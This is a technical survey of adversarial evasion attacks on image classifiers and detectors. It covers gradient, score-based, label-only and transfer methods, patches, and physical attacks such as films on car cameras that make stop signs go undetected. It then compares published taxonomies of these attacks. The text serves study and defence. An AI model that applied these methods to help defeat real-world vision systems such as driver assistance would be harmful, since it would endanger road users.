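# Full-image and partial-image adversarial attacks in white-box, black-box and physical settings

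## What an adversarial attack on an image is

An adversarial attack on an image model is a deliberate change to a picture, or to the thing in the picture, that makes the model give a wrong answer. A person looking at the altered picture usually still sees what was there before. The model, most often a neural network that sorts pictures into classes, puts it in the wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers study these attacks partly for security, since cars, phones and surveillance systems rely on image models, and partly because the models' mistakes are so unlike the ones people make.

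In 2013, two groups showed that deliberate changes to an input could make a classifier mislabel it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 paper, posted online in 2017), studied how an attacker could evade a classifier built to detect attacks. They altered a picture of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7, and they added keywords to malicious PDF files until a malware detector no longer flagged them. Against a simple linear detector, five to ten extra keywords were almost always enough. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what deep networks had learned. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified correctly and changed the pixels by less than two brightness steps in 255 on average. AlexNet then classified the photographs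 as ostriches. Their paper coined the term "adversarial examples". The idea is older than either paper. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by changing a few words in an email. Biggio has a stake in this history because his own work is part of it, but the dates support his account.

Both groups attacked a model that had already been trained. This report covers attacks of that kind, in which the attacker alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. The security literature calls this evasion. Tampering with the training data or the model itself, called poisoning, is a separate subject. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction.

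### Images, classifiers and scores

To a computer, a colour picture is an array of numbers. The example used from here on is a photograph of a stop sign, 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, which is a common input size for image classifiers. It has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 values. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. The values in an altered picture must also stay in that range, because no pixel can be darker than 0 or brighter than 1.

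A classifier is a function f that takes a picture x and returns a score for each class it can recognise. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the usual arrangement in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The network first computes raw scores, called logits, and a final step, the softmax, turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score. For example, a toy classifier that knows only three signs might give a photograph of a stop sign 0.70 for "stop", 0.20 for "speed limit" and 0.10 for "yield", and so correctly label it "stop".

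An adversarial example is an input x′ made by deliberately altering an original input x so that the classifier gets it wrong. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. The classifier must have classified x correctly. *Adversarial Scratches* (Giulivi, Jere and colleagues, 2022) therefore excludes every image that the model already misclassifies before attacking the rest, so that the model's existing errors don't count as successful attacks.

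Many definitions require the perturbation to be too small to notice. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that this excludes some well-known attacks, such as the adversarial patch, a bright, clearly visible pattern on one part of the picture. Their broader definition instead requires that people still accept the original answer for the altered picture. Without some condition of this kind, pasting a photograph of a speed-limit sign over the whole picture could count as an attack, even though "speed limit" would then be the right answer.

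### The loss and its gradient

Altering an image at random is a poor way to find an adversarial example, but the attacker can use the loss to tell which changes help.

A loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on a picture. Training usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. For the stop sign, where that probability is 0.70, the loss is about 0.36. If the probability fell to 0.04, the loss would rise to about 3.2.

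Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal weights that determine its scores, to lower the loss. A procedure called backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. An attacker can use the same procedure but keep the parameters fixed and change the picture instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then a list of 150,528 rates, one for each value in the picture. Raising a value slightly would raise the loss if its rate is positive, and lowering it would do so if the rate is negative.

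The attacker therefore nudges each value in whichever direction makes the loss go up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into an attack that fits on one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters, y the true label, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, and ε is the size of the change, which is the same for every pixel value.

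Nudges too small to see can change the label because there are many of them and they all push the loss in the same direction. Suppose the rates have an average size of 0.005 (an invented figure) and the attacker moves every value by one step in 255. Each nudge adds only about 0.00002 to the loss, but nudging all 150,528 values adds about 3, which is enough to lower the probability of "stop" from 0.70 to roughly 0.04. Nudges of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the loss by less than 0.01.

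Szegedy and colleagues saw this contrast in pictures of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The sum above treats the loss as linear, which is only approximately true of a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this accumulation of tiny changes to be the main cause of adversarial examples. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their method with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The attack's success does not establish that their explanation is correct, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test. If the explanation held,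 an image and its attacked version should lie in the same linear region of the network, a zone within which the output changes along a straight line. They did not, and the path between them was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction.

That is strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues first stated it, but attacks can still use gradients. An attacker can allow for the curvature by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each, which Carlini and Wagner note gives better results than a single step. An attacker who cannot see inside the model cannot compute its gradient directly, and has to estimate it, use the gradient of another model or search without one.

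### When an attack has succeeded

Cross-entropy tells the attacker whether things are going well, but not when to stop. A score of 0.40 for "stop" is enough to win if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25. A score of 0.41 loses if "speed limit" has 0.45. What matters is the gap between the true class and its closest rival, and the margin loss measures exactly that:

L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max f_r(x), with the maximum over all classes r other than y

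In words, it is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. While it is positive, the classifier is right. Once it turns negative, another class has overtaken the true one and the attack has succeeded. For the toy classifier, with invented scores, an attack might go like this:

| Picture | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
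| Partway through the attack | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| End of the attack | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, and Giulivi and colleagues both minimize this loss. It works on logits as well as probabilities, because the softmax preserves the order of the classes and therefore the sign of the margin. Biggio and Roli write the same quantity with the opposite sign, so their attacker maximizes it.

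A margin of −0.04 counts as a success, but a precarious one. Biggio and colleagues observed that a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the decision threshold slightly, so they advised attackers to aim for a confident mistake. Biggio and Roli later called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. The smallest perturbation that works is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but they argued that a security test should limit how much the attacker may change the input and assume the strongest attack within that limit.

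### Which wrong answer, and on how many pictures

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, and only that class counts. The last row of the table is a success for an untargeted attack or one targeting "speed limit", but a failure for one targeting "yield".

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner therefore report each result separately for a wrong class chosen at random, the wrong class that was easiest to reach, and the one that was hardest. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 possible targets to save time. A targeted attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these three cases it refers to.

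For an attack aimed at a target class t, the loss can be the margin reversed, so that the attack minimises the highest other score minus the score of t. In the last row of the table this gives −0.04 for "speed limit" and 0.31 for "yield", which matches the verdicts above. *Square Attack* (2019), which presents a gradient-free attack, reports that this loss took more queries than necessary and uses the cross-entropy of the target class instead. Croce and colleagues also use that cross-entropy loss for their targeted attacks.

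Terminology varies between papers. Biggio and Roli use "error-specific" for what most of the image literature calls targeted, and "error-generic" for untargeted. They reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

Attacks also differ in how many pictures one perturbation has to work on. The attacks described so far are image-specific, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to almost any picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist and how to build one. The algorithm goes through a set of sample pictures one at a time. If the current pattern already changes a picture's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that would push that picture into another class, adds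 this to the pattern, and scales the result back to within a fixed size limit. It makes several passes over the set, until the pattern changes the labels of enough pictures.

A pattern built from 10,000 pictures and limited to 10 brightness steps out of 255 changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on which of six networks was attacked. Against one of the networks, a pattern built from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each class, changed the labels of more than 30% of new pictures. These figures count every changed label, including those on pictures the network had already misclassified. The algorithm does not aim for a particular class, but most of the pictures whose labels changed ended up in a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

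Universal perturbations appeal to attackers because they only need to be computed once. The attacker can then add the same perturbation to each new picture without computing a gradient. An attack can also be both universal and targeted. For instance, Croce and colleagues build patches meant to push many different pictures into one chosen class.

### Three questions about the stop sign

A claim that someone can make a classifier misread the stop sign could mean very different things, even when the attacker's aim is known. Three questions help clarify which is meant.

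An attacker with a copy of the model's parameters can compute the gradient directly, while one who sees only the model's outputs has to work from those.

Attacks differ in which pixels they change and by how much. The attacker might shift all 50,176 pixels by an amount nobody would notice, or change a few as much as the pixel range allows. A 20-by-20 patch covers 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image. A thin line across the sign might cover even fewer.

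An attacker can alter either the image file or the physical object it shows, such as a sign. Editing the file gives exact control over every value that reaches the model. If the attacker puts tape on the sign instead, those values also depend on the camera, the distance and the weather.

"White-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows about the model, while "physical" means that the attacker alters a real object rather than an image file. These properties are independent of each other and of how much of the image changes. For example, an attacker with a copy of the model could compute a sticker's pattern, print it and put it on a real stop sign. This attack would be white-box, physical and partial-image.

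## How published taxonomies sort the attacks

Published taxonomies of adversarial attacks mostly describe the attacker's knowledge of the model in similar ways. They differ much more in where they place physical attacks, and several don't classify attacks by how much of the image changes.

### The NIST scheme

The closest thing to an official scheme comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as its publication AI 100-2 E2025. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, propose a standard vocabulary for the whole field, from poisoned training data to stolen models. They classify attacks on predictive systems, which include image classifiers, along four dimensions:

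- the stage of learning at which the attack happens, either training or deployment;
- the attacker's goal, which is to damage the system's availability, integrity or privacy;
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control of the training data, control of the test inputs or the ability to query the model;
- the attacker's knowledge, which is white-box, black-box or, for anything in between, grey-box.

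Suppose an attacker has a copy of the model and uses it either to shift all 50,176 pixels of the stop-sign photograph or to design a sticker for the metal sign. NIST's scheme classifies both attacks the same way, because in each the attacker works at deployment, violates integrity, controls the test input and has white-box knowledge.

The chapter on evasion covers physical attacks in a single paragraph, within the section on white-box attacks. Its examples are printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, black and white stickers on road signs, and ShapeShifter, an attack on object detectors. The section on black-box attacks has no such paragraph, so a reader could easily conclude that physical attacks are a kind of white-box attack.

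The same chapter contains evidence against that reading. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, some by people wearing masks. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driver's licences past the service while wearing different wigs. A wig is a physical change, and nothing in the account suggests he had the model's parameters.

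The chapter includes little about how much of an image an attack alters. It mentions the norms that measure the size of a perturbation, and it divides video attacks into sparse attacks, which alter a few frames, and dense attacks, which alter all of them. This separates partial from full attacks by the number of frames altered, not by the area altered within an image.

*The Attack Generator*, a taxonomy from 2019, has two top-level dimensions, the threat model and the attack strategy. It starts with the attacker because, it argues, earlier research focused on classes of perturbation that had no bearing on specific security concerns. This criticism is fair for many invisible changes to image files, but weaker for patches and scratches, because the extent of a change helps determine whether anyone could put it on a real sign.

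### Nine schemes side by side

Researchers who work only on images have made narrower schemes for different purposes. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) surveys the field for people who defend classifiers. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 attacks, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) covers both protective and hostile uses of adversarial techniques. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) categorizes attacks for a tool that ranks the risks to a particular system.

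Two other papers sort earlier work mainly to show where their own attack belongs. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (Jere, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that draws lines on an image. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) uses a transparent film stuck on a camera lens.

| Scheme | Axes | Place of physical attacks | Place of extent |
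|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Learning stage; goals; capabilities; knowledge | A paragraph under white-box evasion | No axis; norms, and frames for video |
| Jere and colleagues | Access; norm | No axis | Norms, with white-box patches left over |
| Giulivi and colleagues | Access; metric; perturbation structure; aim | No axis, but a note on whether each method is deployable | Metric and structure |
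| Machado and colleagues | For images: scope, visibility, measurement. For attacks: influence, knowledge, security violation, specificity, computation, approach | One value of visibility | Norms only |
| Zolfi and colleagues | Model task; attack type; knowledge; perturbation type | Attack type: digital or physical | Perturbation type |
| Akhtar and colleagues | None; a glossary of terms | The opposite of digital | Separate entries for norm-bounded perturbations and inserted objects |
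| Guesmi and colleagues | Knowledge; goal; location in the machine-learning pipeline | A separate division into digital and physical | Norms only |
| Shapira and colleagues | Objective; stage; specificity; knowledge; execution mode | Execution mode: digital, physical or hybrid | No axis |
| Guo and colleagues | Knowledge; mechanism; objective; domain | One value of domain | No axis; patches appear under physical attacks |

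Only Zolfi and colleagues use separate axes for the attacker's access to the model, how much of the image is changed, and where the change is made. They describe this scheme in one sentence of a related-work section.

### Where the extent of a change ends up

Giulivi and colleagues give the fullest treatment of extent, which they split between two axes. Their "metric" is the norm that limits the size of the perturbation. Their "structure" is any constraint on its support, the set of pixels it changes. They use structure to sort a dozen methods into sparse, patch, scratch and unstructured attacks. Both axes are necessary because the number of changed pixels does not determine where they are. An attacker allowed to change 400 pixels of the stop-sign photograph could change a single 20-by-20 block or pixels scattered over the whole picture.

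An earlier paper by six of the same people lacks the second axis and puts patch attacks in different groups. Jere and colleagues list white-box attacks by norm, then add a sentence on other gradient-based attacks, which include adversarial patches and LaVAN, a method that puts visible noise in a small region. Among black-box attacks, however, they discuss PatchAttack, which places textured patches on the image, with the attacks bounded by the L0 norm, the count of changed pixels. A patch can belong in that group whatever the attacker's access, since it changes a limited number of pixels, but the L0 norm doesn't measure whether those pixels are close together.

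"Scope" is the term most likely to mislead readers who want to know how much of an image an attack changes. Machado and colleagues use it to separate universal perturbations from image-specific ones, which they call "individual", and *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) uses it in the same sense. Neither use refers to area. The table of algorithms in Machado and colleagues' paper lists LaVAN as both individual and universal, visible, white-box and measured by the L2 norm, but these entries don't show that the noise stays in one part of the image.

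Papers also define "sparse" differently. Zolfi and colleagues use it for noise spread around the entire image, as opposed to a dense perturbation in one location. Giulivi and colleagues use it for attacks that change few pixels. A faint shift of every pixel in the stop-sign photograph would therefore be "sparse" under Zolfi and colleagues' definition but "unstructured" in Giulivi and colleagues' taxonomy.

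### Why "physical" is not a level of access

The phrase "white-box, black-box and physical attacks" reads like a list of three alternatives. None of the nine schemes uses exactly that list, but some contain related mistakes, such as NIST's placement of physical attacks under white-box evasion.

Machado and colleagues treat "physical" as a degree of visibility, alongside "visible" and "optimal", their word for a perturbation that fools the model but that people can't see. These categories overlap, since black and white stickers on a road sign are both physical and visible. Guo and colleagues come nearest to a flat list. They divide attacks by domain into pixel-space, physically realizable and latent-space attacks, and classify the attacker's knowledge of the model separately. Latent-space attacks alter the model's internal representation of an image. Patches are one of their examples of a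 physically realizable attack, although an attacker can also paste a patch into an image file.

The flat list treats white-box, black-box and physical as alternatives, but one attack can belong under two of them. For example, Zolfi and colleagues designed a film for a camera lens, with several blurry coloured ovals meant to stop an object detector from finding stop signs. The attack is white-box because they chose the position, shape and colour of the ovals by computing gradients through YOLOv5, a widely used detector. It is also physical because they printed the film and stuck it on a lens.

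The same experiment also separates the two properties. Zolfi and colleagues tested their attack on YOLOv5 first by blending the pattern into image files and then with the printed film. The detector's average precision on stop signs, a standard measure of detection quality, fell by 42.47% with the edited files and by 42.27% with the film. The attacker had the same knowledge of YOLOv5 in both tests, and only the place of the change differed. They also tried the attack as a black-box attack on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, without using the internals of either detector.

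Part of the confusion may come from the word "access". Akhtar and colleagues define a digital attack as one in which the attacker has full access to the actual digital input to the model, and a physical attack as one that assumes no such access. White-box access, by contrast, is access to the model itself. An attacker can have either kind of access, both or neither:

| | Can edit the digital input | Cannot edit the digital input |
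|---|---|---|
| **Knows the model's parameters** | A researcher edits test images for a downloaded classifier | An attacker uses a copy of the detector to design a film for the lens |
| **Does not know them** | A customer uploads altered pictures to a captioning service | An attacker sticks a plain coloured film on a car's camera |

Zolfi and colleagues demonstrated the last case on a Tesla Model X. Before testing their computed pattern, they put plain coloured films on the car's front camera, which required no calculation on Tesla's model. With a cyan film, the driver-assistance system read a red traffic light as green, and with a red film, it failed to detect a stop sign.

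Physical attacks do not have to be white-box. Guesmi and colleagues list the attacker's level of knowledge as a separate characteristic of the physical attacks they review, which would be pointless if every physical attack were white-box. The best-known physical attacks did use gradients, and Machado and colleagues, for example, record the road-sign sticker attack as white-box. But this reflects how researchers have tended to work and does not justify NIST's arrangement.

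Shapira and colleagues use the separation in a questionnaire for system owners. One question covers how easily an attacker could manipulate the system's inputs digitally, and another how easily the attacker could do so physically. Other questions cover what the attacker knows about the model's design and what feedback the model gives its users. For a system that scores online product reviews, they suggest answering "not possible" to the physical question, which leaves open how much the attacker knows.

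Two other uses of these terms blur the line between digital and physical attacks. Jere and colleagues call their attack on Microsoft's image-captioning service physical, although their method draws scratches into image data. A better term is Akhtar and colleagues' "real-world attack", which means one tested on a real-world system instead of a bare model in a laboratory, and which may be digital or physical. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* applies "digital" to attacks that need access to every pixel. That definition confuses where the change is made with how much of the image it covers, since a patch pasted into a file changes few pixels but is still digital. A physical attack can also extend beyond a patch. Zolfi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin and others printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and fooled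 a classifier, without confining the perturbation to a patch.

### Are transfer attacks black-box or grey-box?

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model and uses it against another. Shapira and colleagues, Machado and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all classify this as a black-box attack. Guesmi and colleagues classify it as a grey-box attack, and use "transferability attacks" as another name for that category. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on patches for the edges of traffic signs, also describes grey-box as the common classification for transfer attacks.

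The disagreement covers only some transfer attacks. Guesmi et al. and Ji et al. both label transfer attacks by where the substitute model came from. If the attacker queries the target, trains a substitute to imitate its answers and attacks the substitute, they call the attack black-box. If the attacker starts with full access to some other model and carries the result over to the target, they call it grey-box.

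"Grey-box" normally suggests that the attacker knows more than in a black-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues use it that way, for an attacker who knows, say, the target's architecture but not its parameters. But an attacker who uses an unrelated model and never queries the target may know less about the target than one who has sent it thousands of pictures. Calling the first attack grey-box and the second black-box can therefore put the less informed attacker in the category for the better informed one.

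The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) defines a black-box attack as one whose examples are generated without knowledge of the target model. It notes that some papers use "semi-black-box" when the attacker has any information about the target. Under this strict definition, an attack that transfers examples from an unrelated model is fully black-box, but a query attack may count only as semi-black-box because it uses the target's outputs.

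NIST's taxonomy is not entirely consistent either. Vassilev and colleagues list transferability among the black-box methods when they introduce evasion, but then give it its own section after the white-box and black-box sections.

Machado and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, for an attacker who has access to the classifier but knows nothing about its defence. Akhtar and colleagues avoid the term and prefer "restricted knowledge white-box" for any attacker who knows more than the model's predictions but less than everything.

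It is better to treat transfer as a method and define the level of access by what the attacker knows about the target. Transfer to an unknown model is then black-box. If the attacker knows the target's architecture or has data resembling its training set, the attack is grey-box by NIST's definition. Shapira and colleagues point out that knowledge of the training data helps an attacker build a closer substitute model, so the difference in access can affect how often the attack works.

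### The names for full-image and partial-image attacks

None of the nine schemes has a category called "full-image" or "partial-image". The distinction is common, but there are no standard terms for it.

The closest established terms for "full-image" and "partial-image" are "global" and "local". *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (2020) groups earlier attacks under those two headings according to the region they perturb. Ji and colleagues also contrast global perturbation patterns with patches that concentrate the change in localized regions. *Reversible Attack based on Local Visual Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) calls a patch a "localized perturbation" but has no matching term for an attack on the whole image.

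Other papers label the two groups by visibility. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) separates imperceptible attacks, which commonly cover the whole image, from perceptible ones, meaning patches. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) also divides the literature into imperceptible and perceptible perturbations, and describes the imperceptible ones as the same size as the image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) instead classifies attacks by what the attacker does to the pixels. A "perturbation attack" adds noise to the input, and a "replacement attack" swaps part of the input for a pattern.

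The terms probably vary because of the field's history. The attacks that made the subject famous spread a faint change over an entire image file. The adversarial patch then confined the change to a small region, removed the limit on its strength and made it visible. Area, visibility and method all changed together, so researchers could name the attacks after any of them. "Patch" has become a standard term, but its opposite is called "global", "imperceptible", "norm-based" or "unstructured", depending on the paper.

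However, the visibility of a perturbation is a poor guide to how much of the image it covers. The 2020 paper that uses "global" and "local" is about patches that people cannot see. Machado and colleagues list the fast gradient sign method, which can change every pixel value, as capable of producing both invisible and visible perturbations.

The contrast between adding and replacing doesn't hold up mathematically. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* writes a replacement attack with a mask m, which is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere:

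x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + v ⊙ m

Here v is the attacker's pattern and ⊙ means value-by-value multiplication. Rearranging the terms gives x′ = x + m ⊙ (v − x), which is the original plus a perturbation, so every replacement is also an addition. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* gives the same equation for patches, and Jere and colleagues give it for scratches, with different symbols.

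The mask also defines "full-image" and "partial-image" without reference to visibility or the attacker's tools. In a full-image attack, the mask may be 1 everywhere, and a limit on the size of each change usually keeps the picture recognisable. In a partial-image attack, some of the mask must be 0. Sparse attacks count as partial-image because the attacker cannot change every pixel. They are the case most likely to cause doubt, since the attacker may choose pixels anywhere in the picture.

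## What the attacker knows of the model

Suppose an attacker may shift every pixel value in the stop-sign photograph by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. What the attacker knows about the classifier doesn't change that limit, but it affects how they find a perturbation within it and how much work the search takes. For an attacker without the model's parameters, much of that work consists of queries, each of which involves submitting one picture and reading the output.

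### With the parameters: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single jump of the fast gradient sign method with many smaller steps. Madry and others introduced it, and it has become the standard white-box test. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, describe the update, which in the notation used earlier is:

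xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which brings the picture back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Under the L∞ norm, which limits the largest single change, the projection treats each value separately and moves any value more than ε from its original back to a distance of exactly ε. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range.

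The table shows what a single step does to one pixel of the photograph. The numbers are invented, with a limit of ε = 8 and a step size of α = 3.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 252 | 60 | 70 |
| Value before this step | 254 | 53 | 73 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + |
| After the step | 257 | 50 | 76 |
| After projection | 257 | 52 | 76 |
| After clipping | 255 | 52 | 76 |

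The blue value is far enough from its limits to change by the full step. The green value had already fallen by 7 and can fall by only 1 more. The red value is within 8 of its original, but no value can exceed 255.

When the limit is on Euclidean length (the L2 norm), the projection instead scales the whole perturbation down uniformly to fit.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, so the attacker can try again from another point if one attempt gets stuck. An older version, the basic iterative method, starts from the original picture. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, note that researchers often treat the two as the same attack.

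Each step of a white-box attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which give the attacker all 150,528 rates of change at once. No black-box attacker can get this much information with so little computation.

### With the scores: estimating the gradient

An attacker who sees every class score can still calculate the loss, which depends only on the scores, but not its gradient. The most direct way to estimate the gradient is by finite differences, where the attacker raises one input value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two losses.

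∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

In this formula, h is a small number and eᵢ is a perturbation that changes only value i. Each value takes two queries, so one gradient for the stop-sign photograph takes 301,056 queries. At ten queries a second, a single step of PGD takes more than eight hours.

Later attacks change all the values at once, in random directions. Natural evolution strategies, a method from general optimization, draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ and averages them, weighting each by how much the loss rises along it:

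g ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σ [J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here σ sets how far the attacker moves along each direction. The attacker can choose n, and might use only 50 directions, which take 100 queries, but the estimate will be very rough. For a picture with d values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. With 50 directions and 150,528 values, it is about 0.02. To reach even 0.1, the attacker needs about 1,500 directions, or 3,000 queries. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d.

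Black-box attackers therefore try to search fewer dimensions. If the useful part of the gradient lay in a known space of 1,000 dimensions, testing ten directions in that space would take 20 queries and give an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to that part.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that such a space exists. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual class scores. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the gradient at any one picture therefore lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. The argument is sound, but it doesn't tell a black-box attacker which dimensions those are. They change from picture to picture, and computing them requires the parameters. Liu and colleagues therefore approximate the space with another model, which gives their attacker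 more than query access.

Random search uses no gradient. Square Attack, mentioned earlier, begins by raising or lowering the pixel values in vertical stripes of the image by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, moves all the values in it to the upper or lower limit of the permitted range, and submits the result to the model. The attacker keeps the change if the loss improves and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and get smaller. Each trial changes only one square, but the finished perturbation covers the whole image, so this is a full-image attack.

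The method takes little computation and is surprisingly effective. In *SoK*, a systematic review of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that its first query, before any feedback, fooled an ImageNet classifier on about 35% of pictures. Some pictures are easy to attack, so an average query count can hide a large group that needed almost no search. They also report that random search tends to do better when the attacker has a fixed L∞ limit, and gradient estimation when the aim is to make the perturbation as small as possible.

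### With the label alone: walking along the boundary

Finite differences fail when the model returns only a label. A tiny change to the stop-sign photograph in either direction leaves the label at "stop", so the difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing about the gradient.

The label carries information only near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can flip it. Decision-based attackers therefore start with an image that the model does not label as a stop sign, such as heavy noise or a photograph of a speed-limit sign, and move it towards the picture of the stop sign while keeping the label wrong. The label is wrong from the start, but the perturbation is very large, so the attacker uses queries to shrink it.

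The Boundary Attack, the first of this kind, does so by a random walk. At each step the attacker tries a small random change that keeps the picture about as far from the original, combined with a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the new picture if its label is still wrong, and discards it and tries another if the label has gone back to "stop". The picture moves along the boundary and gradually gets closer to the original.

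HopSkipJump replaces much of this wandering with an estimate of the boundary's direction. It repeats three operations:

1. The attacker draws a straight line between the current wrong picture and the original and finds where the label changes by repeated halving. Ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the line.
2. From that point, the attacker tries many small random moves, counting +1 for each that leaves the label wrong and −1 for each that restores "stop". The average of the moves, multiplied by these signs, points roughly away from the "stop" region.
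3. The attacker takes a step in that direction, further into the wrong class, which makes room for another move towards the original.

The second operation resembles natural evolution strategies, except that each query returns a sign instead of a measured change in the loss. Both need more random moves for a good estimate as the number of values grows.

Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker can't see the model's scores. In Suya and colleagues' comparison, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of pictures within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the scores succeeded on nearly all of them.

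### Without queries: attacking a substitute

A transfer attack needs no queries before the final attempt if the attacker downloads the substitute model instead of training it on the target's outputs. The attacker runs a white-box attack such as PGD on the substitute and submits the resulting image to the target.

A perturbation computed on one network can work on another partly because models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries that partly coincide, according to research cited by NIST (2025). Gradients also help explain this. If the two models' gradients at the same picture point even slightly the same way, a step that raises the substitute's loss also tends to raise the target's. If the cosine between them were 0.1 (an invented figure), then by the estimate above, the attacker would get, without querying the target, a direction as good as one that would otherwise need 3,000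 queries to find.

The transfer can fail because, after enough steps, the perturbation relies on quirks of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Most research on transfer aims to prevent this. Attackers average the gradient over successive steps or neighbouring regions, randomly resize or otherwise alter the picture before each gradient computation, attack several substitutes together, or target the network's intermediate features instead of its final scores. According to NIST, Demontis and others found that success depends largely on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

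Suya and colleagues show that an attacker can tell little from substitute networks about how well an attack will work on the target. They attacked 100 ImageNet pictures using four substitutes, allowing changes of up to 16/255. Success on the substitutes reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. Running one attack longer raised its success on the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. The loss on the substitutes was no better as a guide. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the substitutes kept improving until the end.

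Those high rates come from favourable conditions. The substitutes included DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the targets included larger models from the same families, such as DenseNet-201, ResNet-101 and VGG-19. All the models were trained on the same ImageNet classes. When Suya and colleagues halved the permitted change to 8 steps, the rates for some untargeted attacks fell below 60%.

### What 164 black-box attacks assume

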